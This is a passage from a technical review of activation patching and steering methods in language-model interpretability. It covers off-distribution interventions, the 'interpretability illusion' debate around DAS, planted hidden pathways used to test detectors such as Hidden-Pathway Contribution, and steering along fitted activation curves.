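| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The two names change places | 0.919 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names, none repeated | 0.509 |
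| Choosing a later year | A different year | 0.513 |

In larger models the agreement was sometimes even lower, at 0.15 for the three-name version in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL. One Name Mover head in GPT-2 small had the largest effect of any head when restored, at 2.58, but ranked twelfth when corrupted, with an effect of only 0.29.

The distance in this work is between two natural activations, so it doesn't measure divergence from the natural distribution. A component's activation can change a lot and stay within its natural range. But the two middle runs in the first table combine a component from one prompt with the rest of the network from another, and those combinations may never occur naturally. The further apart the two prompts are, the more the result can depend on how the network responds to these combinations.

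The effect of patching several components together can also differ from the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers and found peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as that sum. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads helped while the circuit was working but favoured the wrong name once the circuit's outputs were replaced.

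Always using the closest possible prompt, as these results might suggest, can hide real parts of a mechanism. Swapping the two names leaves a repeated name in the sentence, so the heads that detect repetition still detect one. When each head was corrupted in turn using this prompt, none of the circuit's four induction heads, which help to detect the repeated name, ranked in the top 26, but one ranked second when the prompt used three unrelated names instead. A researcher has to choose a prompt different enough to remove the relevant information, even though this makes the interaction larger.

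The interaction between a particular pair of heads can still be small. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* tested whether a Name Mover's effect stayed the same after a change to an S-Inhibition head. It used the same four-run comparison, but changed only those two heads and fixed the output of both. In the median run, the root-mean-square change in the Name Mover's effect over 256 combinations of values was 2.62% of the effect's typical size. The largest change in a run was typically 17.4%. In a replication on 24 new prompts, the average changes for all eight sentence templates were below limits set in advance.

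The study reports this result as exploratory, partly because a planned comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive. S-Inhibition heads affect the Name Mover mainly by changing where it attends, and the test excluded this effect by fixing the Name Mover's output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' limit suggests another reason the interaction was so much smaller here. They changed the whole prompt around each head, whereas this test changed only one other head, which shifts the rest of the network's activations much less.

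## Constructed networks in which an intervention works through the wrong pathway

Interventions often push activations outside the model's natural distribution, but this matters only if the network's response leads a researcher to a false conclusion. Small networks with hand-picked weights can show when this happens, because a reader can follow every number from the intervention to the output.

### Harmless divergence and the null space

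A layer typically begins by multiplying an activation h by a weight matrix W. The null space of W is the set of vectors v for which Wv is zero. Adding such a vector changes the activation without changing the product:

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

For example, suppose a unit adds two coordinates. Replacing (1, 2) with (101, −98) leaves the sum at 3, so later layers receive the same value even if no natural activation is close to the new one. Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence harmless to claims about the result of the multiplication, but it can still harm claims about the steps inside the multiplication. Measuring the first coordinate's contribution after this change would give 101 instead of 1.

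The same idea extends to the rest of the network. A vector is in the behavioural null space for a set of activations if adding it to any of them leaves the model's output unchanged. Adding the vector may still change activations in the layers between the intervention and the output, so a claim about one of those layers could be wrong even though the output is the same.

A swap can also be harmless because the network's output doesn't depend on the difference it makes. Suppose one coordinate is naturally 1 when another variable is low and 3 when that variable is high, but the network uses only the coordinate's sign. A swap that combines 1 with a high value creates a pair that never occurs naturally, but the output doesn't change because 1 and 3 are both positive.

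Grant and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the harmless divergences in advance, because whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being made. A researcher may even deliberately move an activation along the null space to check that the output stays the same.

### A hidden pathway in a three-unit network

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or makes the model's behaviour change in contexts that the researcher didn't test. Their example of a hidden pathway is a network that receives an activation with four coordinates and feeds it to three ReLU units:

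u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference of the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B activation.

| Activation | h | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, natural | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
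| A2, natural | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1, natural | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2, natural | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 plus the vector | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 plus the vector | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Midpoint of A1 and A2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intervention makes the network classify both B activations as A, so the claim about its effect is true. But B1 gets its entire score from u₃, which is zero on every natural input, so it would be wrong to conclude that the network normally recognises class A this way. On B2, the intervention works through u₁, the same unit that recognises A1.

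To confirm that divergence caused the effect, Grant and colleagues moved each altered activation to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of that class's natural activations, which here is the line segment from A1 to A2. The score fell to zero, and they concluded that the intervention had worked only because it moved activations out of the natural region.

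However, this test can't support that conclusion. For both altered activations, the nearest point is the midpoint of A1 and A2, which is the only point on the line with a score of zero. The test therefore removes the effect for B2 as well, although B2 never used the hidden unit. The midpoint is also not a natural activation, even though it lies inside the convex hull, and the network doesn't assign it to class A.

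The diagnosis is still right for B1, because the table shows directly that u₃ supplies the whole score. Switching off u₃ is a better test, because it lowers B1's score from 0.5 to 0 and leaves B2's at 0.25. Grant and colleagues also suggest checking which ReLU units an intervention activates, which also separates the two cases correctly.

Even so, B2's success doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A. The three weighted coordinates in u₁ sum to 0.375 + 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.75, above the threshold of 0.5. The last 0.25 comes from h₄, which is zero in both natural class-A activations. Without it, the sum would only equal the threshold and the score would be zero. An ordinary unit can therefore respond to an unnatural combination of inputs, and checking which units are active would not detect this.

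### Dormant behavioural changes

An intervention can appear to work in every context a researcher tries and still change the model's behaviour elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They illustrate it by adding a third class and a number c, which represents the context, to the same network:

score for A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

score for B = 0.25

score for C = u₃ + c − 1

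The network chooses the highest score, and A wins a tie with B. The hidden unit u₃ now raises C's score as well as A's.

| Context | A1, natural | B1 plus the vector | B2 plus the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.5 | A | A | A |
| c = 1 | A | C | A |
| c = 1.5 | C | C | C |

A researcher who tested only contexts where c is below 0.75 would find that the intervention reliably turns B into A. When c is above 0.75, the altered B1 becomes C instead. Grant and colleagues put the threshold for natural inputs at 1, but with their weights it is at least 1.25, because C's score must also exceed B's fixed score of 0.25. Between 0.75 and 1.25, the intervention produces an answer that no natural input would produce in the same context. The altered B2 avoids this problem because its u₃ is zero.

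Testing only at low values of c would never reveal the change. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* similarly argues that adding a term to an explanation doesn't change how well it fits the data if the term is zero in every state the experiment covers. Grant and colleagues accept that testing every context is infeasible, and recommend reporting any divergence outside the null space and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

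### How a search can find a hidden pathway

In the three-unit network, the researcher activated the hidden unit by accident. But methods such as DAS search for whichever direction produces the predicted output, so they may find a hidden pathway whenever it produces that output well enough. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen even when a researcher swaps values only between natural runs.

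Suppose a and b are perpendicular directions of length 1. The activation along a varies with the concept under study but has no effect on the output. The activation along b can change the output but has the same value in every natural run. Patching along either direction alone does nothing. Now consider the direction halfway between them:

v = (a + b)/√2

If the two runs differ by δ along a, they differ by δ/√2 along v. Patching along v therefore adds:

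(δ/√2) × v = (δ/2)a + (δ/2)b

The patch moves the activation by δ/2 along b, although the runs did not differ along b. The difference along a therefore activates a normally dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues also proved that equal parts of a and b give the strongest effect. If the patched direction v makes an angle θ with a, the shift along b is δ cos θ sin θ, which is largest at 45 degrees.

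The example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches activations from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
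| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₃ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The halfway direction has the same effect as h₃, the unit that carries x to the output in normal runs. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because a researcher who looked only at outputs would conclude that the halfway direction carries x.

### The illusion in GPT-2 small

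Makelov and colleagues expected to find the illusion in MLP layers. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons, but the vector it adds to the residual stream has only 768 coordinates. The null space of the output matrix therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, along which the neurons' activations can vary with a concept without changing the layer's output.

The experiment used the indirect object identification task. The S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal to the later Name Mover heads whether the repeated name came first or second. The layer 8 MLP is between these two groups, but earlier work had found that it contributes little to the task.

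Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Each patch came from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch should make the model predict the wrong name. They tested the directions on names and sentence templates that were not in the DAS training data.

They then removed the part of each direction that does not affect later computation. For the MLP, this was the part in the null space of its output matrix. Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so there they removed the part that does not directly affect the three main Name Mover heads.

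| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A 100% reduction means the model no longer prefers the right name, and a larger reduction means it prefers the wrong one on average. Patching the MLP direction removed nearly half the preference, but patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened it. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when its null-space part was removed, as expected if the effect is an illusion. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test.

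Other evidence supports this difference. The residual-stream direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the Name Movers' attention was most sensitive, and only the S-Inhibition heads had output along it that depended on the order of the names. By contrast, when Makelov and colleagues gave the MLP random weights, DAS still found a direction there, with an even stronger effect than the original. Whether such a direction exists therefore seems to depend more on where the MLP is than on anything it learned.

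They found the same pattern when GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Patching one MLP direction could make the model give the answer to another fact, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's null-space part or patched the whole MLP. They also showed that such a patch is nearly equivalent to a common method for editing facts by changing an MLP's weights. This could explain why these edits work even in layers that don't appear to store the fact.

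### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". Natural activations usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that describes this variation will often lie partly in the null space. They call this "a simple fact about the geometry of representations" and think methods such as DAS should be able to discover it.

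Wu and colleagues also argued that the null-space test can reject a correct direction. In the copying network, the null space contains every vector for which 2h₂ + h₃ is zero. The direction of h₃ splits into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched from x = 5 into x = 1 using only the remaining part, the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The patch kept only 20% of the effect, so the test seemed to classify h₃ as an illusion.

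This result depends on the vector's length. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, which Makelov and colleagues used, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues expected correcting the length to strengthen their result, but it raises the output to 5, so h₃ passes the test.

The halfway direction also passes the test. The network has only one output, so removing the null-space part of either direction leaves the same line, through (0, 2, 1). The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, and this still supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test. However, the example doesn't refute the test in GPT-2, whose MLP has 768 output coordinates, because two directions can remain different there after their null-space parts are removed.

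Wu and colleagues also objected that the MLP result was too weak to need explaining. The patch made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, although the unpatched model did the task correctly 91.6% of the time. They considered this a failure to find any structure. They pointed out that a large percentage reduction in the model's preference for the right name can be trivial. For example, lowering that name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference without changing the model's answer.

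In this experiment, however, the model initially favoured the right name by odds of about 33 to 1 on average. Removing 46.7% of that preference on the logarithmic scale would still leave odds of about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to the answer, so one can matter without changing it by itself.

Wu and colleagues' own replication supports this argument. They obtained almost the same accuracies, about 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP. When they ran DAS on each attention head in layer 8 separately, every head scored 0%, including the two that earlier work had identified as S-Inhibition heads. A low score for one component is therefore weak evidence that it is uninvolved.

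Wu and colleagues also criticised Makelov and colleagues for comparing how strongly activations vary inside and outside the null space, because variation alone doesn't show an effect on the output. This criticism weakens some of the supporting evidence, but not the results in the table, which come from interventions.

The reply's criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Each direction only had to make the model return the other fact's answer, so it may not work for facts outside that pair. The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the illusion seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both that version and the reply.

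### What remains in dispute

The two groups largely agree on the measurements but not on what counts as part of the network's mechanism. The copying network shows why this is hard to settle. If a researcher patches everything except the halfway direction, the hidden units become (3, −2, 5) and the output stays at 1, because the rise in h₃ adds 4 and the change in h₂ subtracts 4. One could therefore describe the network as carrying x in three ways, two of which cancel, as in x − x + x. Wu and colleagues regard this as a legitimate alternative. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the hidden units makes the halfway direction look like the normal route and h₃ look like part of an unused one.

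They argue that this freedom is more limited in a real model. In GPT-2, the rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, although MLPs and attention heads seem to have different functions. They also think it unlikely that every MLP between two communicating components contains signals that cancel almost exactly, especially since the illusion appears even with random weights. They acknowledge that they have no general definition of the true explanation.

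A direction is not necessarily an illusion just because it has a larger effect than the whole activation containing it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that the effects of patching perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. By this rule, the rest of GPT-2's layer 8 MLP would strengthen the preference for the right name by about 55%. But the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also has a larger effect than its whole activation, 140.7% compared with 123.6%.

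Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the usual training objective for DAS. It keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it favours directions whose effect the rest of the activation would normally counteract. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction just before the output changed the model's answer three times as much as replacing the entire input did. Training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input removed most of the excess across 14 models.

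Makelov and colleagues recommend running such searches in the residual stream and checking how the resulting direction works inside the model. Information can bypass an MLP through the residual stream, but everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through the residual stream. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also chooses subspaces that share as little information as possible, so that a researcher can combine their values more freely. In the copying network, this would exclude the halfway direction, because its value and the rest of the activation each determine x completely. These precautions make the illusion less likely, but testing how well they work requires a network whose mechanism researchers already know, such as one with a planted pathway.

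## Experiments with hidden pathways planted in language models

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful interventions used the model's own mechanism, so a method for identifying them can't be checked against known answers. Liu and Chen made such a check possible by adding hidden pathways to trained language models. They could then switch the pathways off and see which interventions still worked.

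Most of their experiments used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In total they ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations of model, task, layer, pathway type and other settings.

### How a planted pathway stays silent

In both main tasks, the model chooses between two words. In the agreement task, "The keys near the cabinet" should be followed by "are", not "is". In the pronoun task, "The king from Paris said that" should be followed by "he", not "she". The margin is the score of one word minus the score of the other. Liu and Chen kept only prompts that the model answered correctly with a margin above 1. An intervention succeeds if it makes the model give the answer to a matching prompt, such as one with "key" instead of "keys".

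A planted unit takes its input x from the activation that enters a later MLP at the last token. It measures x along a direction u:

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

b = (largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt) + buffer

Because the threshold b is higher than any value of u·x that the benchmark prompts produce, the unit outputs zero on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. For example, suppose u·x never exceeds 3 on these prompts, its standard deviation is 1, and the buffer is 0.5, so the threshold is 3.5. An intervention that raises u·x to 4.5 then gives an output of 1. This shifts the margin by about 3, because Liu and Chen scaled most pathways to have that effect for each standard deviation above the threshold.

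The buffer was between 0.05 and 0.8 standard deviations, so an intervention could activate a unit by going only slightly beyond the natural range. The units are also inactive only on the benchmark prompts, so other text might activate one without any intervention.

Each configuration had 24 planted units. Half responded to directions in which natural activations vary a lot, which an intervention can reach by overshooting. The other half responded to directions in which natural activations hardly vary, as in the subspace illusion. Liu and Chen built four families of pathway:

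- **Silent:** new units that add directly to the scores of output words.
- **Hijack:** units that drive one existing neuron with a large effect on the answer.
- **Distributed:** units that spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** units that spread a stronger drive over 128 existing neurons, but with each neuron clipped to its natural range.

An in-range pathway can still change the answer because many small shifts add up. If each of the 128 neurons shifts the margin by 0.05, together they shift it by 6.4. Each neuron stays within its natural range, and only the combination of values is unnatural. The silent, hijack and distributed pathways are visible, meaning that they take individual units outside their natural range.

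Suppose an intervention produces the intended answer with a margin of 2. If the margin falls to 0.5 when the pathways are off, they supplied most of it, but the intervention would have succeeded without them. If it falls to −1, the success depended on the pathways, and Liu and Chen call it a wrong-mechanism success. Their broader label, pathway-dominated, covers any intervention in which the pathways supply more than half of the margin, including both examples.

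### Why distance fails as a detector

An obvious way to find wrong-mechanism successes is to look for altered activations that are far from natural ones. Liu and Chen tested two simple measures of this at the point of intervention. Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from the altered activation to the closest natural one. Local-PCA distance, which Grant and colleagues also used, is the distance from the altered activation to the flat region spanned by the main directions in which its 30 nearest natural activations vary.

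They evaluated each measure by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success has a higher value on that measure than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two wrong-mechanism successes have distances of 2 and 5, and three genuine ones have distances of 3, 4 and 6. The wrong-mechanism success has the greater distance in two of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.33.

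Both measures performed poorly. On the pronoun task, they scored 0.21 to 0.46 across all models and pathway families. On the agreement task, they scored 0.20 to 0.47 in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B, and close to chance, 0.47 to 0.62, in the Pythia models. A researcher who trusted the successes nearest to natural activations would often have favoured the wrong ones.

Distance was more informative when Liu and Chen included failed interventions. Local-PCA distance then scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at identifying pathway-dominated interventions. But these scores don't apply when a researcher is deciding whether to believe a successful experiment, because the researcher has already excluded the failures.

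Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can alter the decision after a small, ordinary-looking change, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. If so, the result depends partly on how strong the pathways are. Liu and Chen used fixed strengths, and distance might better detect weaker pathways that need a larger change.

More elaborate measures did better in some cases but were unreliable. One, from Grant and colleagues, takes the unnatural part of an altered activation, adds it to natural runs, and records the largest change in the answer. Its AUROC among successes ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

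### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines what happens after the intervention. It requires natural prompts but no information about where the pathways are:

1. Run the model on natural prompts. For each answer, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Carry out the intervention and note the answer and its margin, m.
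3. Repeat the intervention, but clamp each later neuron to its range in natural runs that gave the same answer. Any value outside the range moves to the nearest limit.
4. Record the new margin, m′, in favour of the same answer.

The score is the lost margin divided by the median size of the margin on natural prompts, M:

HPC = max(0, m − m′) / M

If clamping reduces the margin from 4 to 1 and M is 2, HPC is 1.5. If the intervention changes the activation only along the null space of the next computation, it does not affect later neurons, so HPC is zero.

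In the three-unit network from the previous section, clamping would remove B1's score, which comes from the hidden unit, but not B2's, which comes from an ordinary unit that stays within its natural range.

Liu and Chen also tried a version that first moves each layer's activation into the flat region around its nearest natural neighbours and then clamps it. This can alter an unnatural combination even when every neuron is within range. The table gives AUROCs among successful interventions for two of the eight pairings of model and task:

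| Model and task | Pathway | Local-PCA distance | HPC | HPC with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, pronouns | Silent | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2 small, pronouns | Hijack | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, pronouns | Distributed | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 small, pronouns | In-range | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | Silent | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | Hijack | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
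| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | Distributed | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | In-range | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

For visible pathways, HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00 across all four models. This is an easy test, because HPC tests for exactly the kind of activity these pathways produce. With silent pathways, clamping is almost the same as switching them off, which is how Liu and Chen determined the right answer. They treat these results as a sanity check.

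A more informative comparison is with a simpler detector, which measures how unusual the later activations are without testing whether the answer depends on them. It scored between 0.57 and 0.94 on visible pathways. Unusual activations are therefore a weaker sign of a wrong mechanism than a loss of margin after clamping.

In-range pathways are harder to detect. HPC scored 0.94 on the agreement task in GPT-2 small, but 0.39 to 0.70 in the other seven cases. Projection raised the score to 0.73 to 0.85 in the Pythia models. On the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, no detector was reliably better than chance. Liu and Chen consider in-range pathways an unsolved problem.

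These scores are averages over configurations, and individual configurations can vary a lot. When Liu and Chen reran one on a different GPU with the same code and seed, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and HPC's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Local-PCA distance still scored below chance, at 0.26. Pooling the successes from all configurations also lowered HPC's score for visible pathways on the GPT-2 pronoun task, from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77.

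### What DAS finds when a hidden pathway exists

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways. DAS could then choose between the model's own mechanism and the planted one. The table shows the share of its successes that were pathway-dominated, with ranges over the three visible families:

| Model | Pronoun task | Agreement task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
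| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On the pronoun task, DAS found the planted pathways almost every time. It rarely used them on the agreement task in GPT-2 small, where Liu and Chen say the natural signal is strong. An optimiser therefore doesn't always use a planted pathway, but it will when the pathway is easier to exploit than the natural mechanism.

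The pathways also made DAS look more successful. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, it succeeded on 87–91% of examples when visible pathways were present, compared with 68% with in-range pathways, which it rarely used. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, so training favors pathways with strong effects whether or not the network normally uses them.

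In a further test, Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the 32 directions in which natural activations varied most, as well as the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. On the GPT-2 pronoun task, this restricted DAS succeeded on only 1.3% of examples without planted pathways. With visible pathways, it succeeded on 12–26%, and every success was pathway-dominated. In the larger models, between 76% and 100% of pronoun successes were pathway-dominated.

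Liu and Chen tried to discourage this with an on-manifold penalty. During training, DAS lost points when later MLP activations moved away from the main directions of variation in natural runs with the intended answer. The table shows the results for the GPT-2 pronoun task with visible pathways:

| Search | Successful interventions | Pathway-dominated share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DAS | 94–98% | 98.5–100% |
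| Ordinary DAS with penalty | 87–89% | 4.5–4.7% |
| Restricted DAS | 34.5–66% | 100% |
| Restricted DAS with penalty | 17–41% | 92–100% |

The penalty redirected ordinary DAS to the model's own mechanism, with a modest loss of success. It couldn't do the same for restricted DAS, which had no access to the main natural signal. The penalty made false successes rarer, but nearly all the remaining successes were false. A researcher who searches only part of the activation space could therefore be misled even with the penalty. Liu and Chen tested it only in GPT-2 small, with an intervention at layer 2 and pathways at layer 4.

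### How often this happens in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what can happen when a hidden pathway exists, but they don't show how often training produces one, because Liu and Chen chose the number of pathways, their strength, and how close their thresholds were to natural values. They looked for natural cases by running interventions in the four models without planted pathways. They flagged a success if HPC was above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin.

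Very few standard interventions were flagged. Among successful full patches, difference-of-means patches and ordinary DAS interventions, at most 0.8% were flagged in any model and task, and in most cases none were. These tests included indirect object identification in every model except Pythia-1.4B.

Restricted DAS gave a different result in one model. The table shows what happened when Liu and Chen excluded only the direction of greatest natural variation and the direction that ordinary DAS had found:

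| Model and task | Successes | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, all three tasks | 2,232 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 154 | 49 (32%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 71 | 10 (14%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, indirect object | 206 | 0 |

Excluding the four directions of greatest variation instead of one gave almost the same share on the agreement task, 47 of 155. All the flagged cases came from interventions at the last token in layer 20. They involved neurons that are often active in natural runs but that the intervention pushed outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates for wrong-mechanism successes because there is no planted pathway to switch off as a check.

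As a positive control, the same threshold was applied to known wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. It flagged 80–94% of those that used visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. The low rate for standard interventions is therefore good evidence that they seldom rely on pathways like the visible ones, at least on these tasks, but it is almost no evidence about in-range pathways. Even if 20% of successes relied on in-range pathways, a 2.6% detection rate would flag only about 0.5% of all successes, which is within the observed range.

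The positive control measures how many wrong-mechanism successes HPC catches, not how many genuine ones it flags, so it also doesn't show that a flagged success is false. A small additional experiment suggests that HPC can flag many genuine successes. In Qwen2.5-1.5B with hijack pathways, HPC was above 1 for 283 successes, but only 116 successes depended on the pathways, so at least 167 of the flagged interventions would have produced the same answer without them. HPC measures a loss of margin, and an intervention can lose a lot of margin and still succeed. Self-repair is another complication, since later layers may respond to the clamping itself.

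HPC can also miss a pathway that runs through attention or another token position, because it clamps only MLP neurons at the last token. This is a practical concern because Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, in unmodified models of up to a billion parameters, DAS often had an effect at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect. Most of DAS's effect in those places ran through attention.

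No one seems to have independently replicated Liu and Chen's benchmark or replied to it yet. However, in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found related false successes in unmodified models, and these don't require a normally inactive pathway. They trained an intervention on Pythia-1B to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural. The intervention worked well, even though English has no such rule and the model should therefore have no mechanism for it.

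The search was slightly more flexible than ordinary DAS because, after rotating the activations, it could also stretch and skew two of the coordinates. A small example shows why this matters. Let g be −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and let n be negative for singular and positive for plural. "The man" has (g, n) = (−1, −3), and "the woman" has (1, −3). Patching from "the woman" into "the man" along the direction halfway between g and n gives (0, −2), which is still singular.

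Suppose the search uses g and n − 3g as its two coordinates. For "the man", n − 3g is 0. If the researcher changes g to 1 and keeps n − 3g at 0, n becomes 3 and the model will choose a plural verb. The new state, (1, 3), could be the ordinary activation for "the women". The intervention has linked two unrelated properties, but the resulting activation may still be natural, so neither distance nor clamping is certain to reveal the mistake.

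The idea that gender controls verb number is implausible, but Sutter and colleagues found the same problem with a plausible hypothesis about addition. When a person adds 27 and 64, the units digits sum to more than 9, so 1 carries over to the tens. One hypothesis in an existing interpretability benchmark was that language models might represent this carry as a separate variable. Using the more flexible search on Llama-3.1-8B, Sutter and colleagues found a way to control the tens digit by swapping the supposed carry between sums.

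Yet removing the two directions that the search had found lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Self-repair could hide some of the damage, but a second test also counts against the carry explanation. The same search could use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no carry in ordinary addition would do.

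## Comparisons of straight-line steering with steering kept near natural activations

Keeping an intervention near natural activations can show how much of an effect depends on leaving the natural distribution. It can't prevent every false conclusion, since Sutter and colleagues' gender intervention may have produced ordinary activations and still misled. Several groups have built interventions that stay near natural activations and compared them with straight-line steering.

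### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft and colleagues, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The activations for the seven possible answers form a loop in weekday order, and their method follows the loop instead of cutting across it:

1. Record the activation at layer 28 for many questions, and reduce it to the 64 directions in which the activations vary most.
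2. Average the activations of all questions with the same answer, which gives one centre for each day.
3. Fit a smooth closed curve through the seven centres in weekday order.
4. To steer from Tuesday to Friday, take 50 points along the curve, put each one into the model in place of its own activation, and record the probability of each day.

They then did the same with 50 points on the straight line. The probability moved through neighbouring days in turn along the curve, but jumped between non-neighbouring days along the straight line. Near the line's midpoint, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

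To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's average outputs without any intervention. The distance between a steered output p and a natural output q is:

distance = −ln(Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

For example, suppose a natural output gives Wednesday a probability of 0.8 and Tuesday and Thursday 0.1 each, and a steered output gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The sum is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the distance is 0.22. Identical outputs have a distance of zero. The table shows the cumulative distance from the nearest natural output along each path:

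| Task | Straight line | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also started from a path of natural outputs and had an optimiser find activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting activation path matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the values were 0.47 and 0.24. The optimiser could change only 32 of the 64 coordinates, so quite different activations outside its search space might produce the same outputs.

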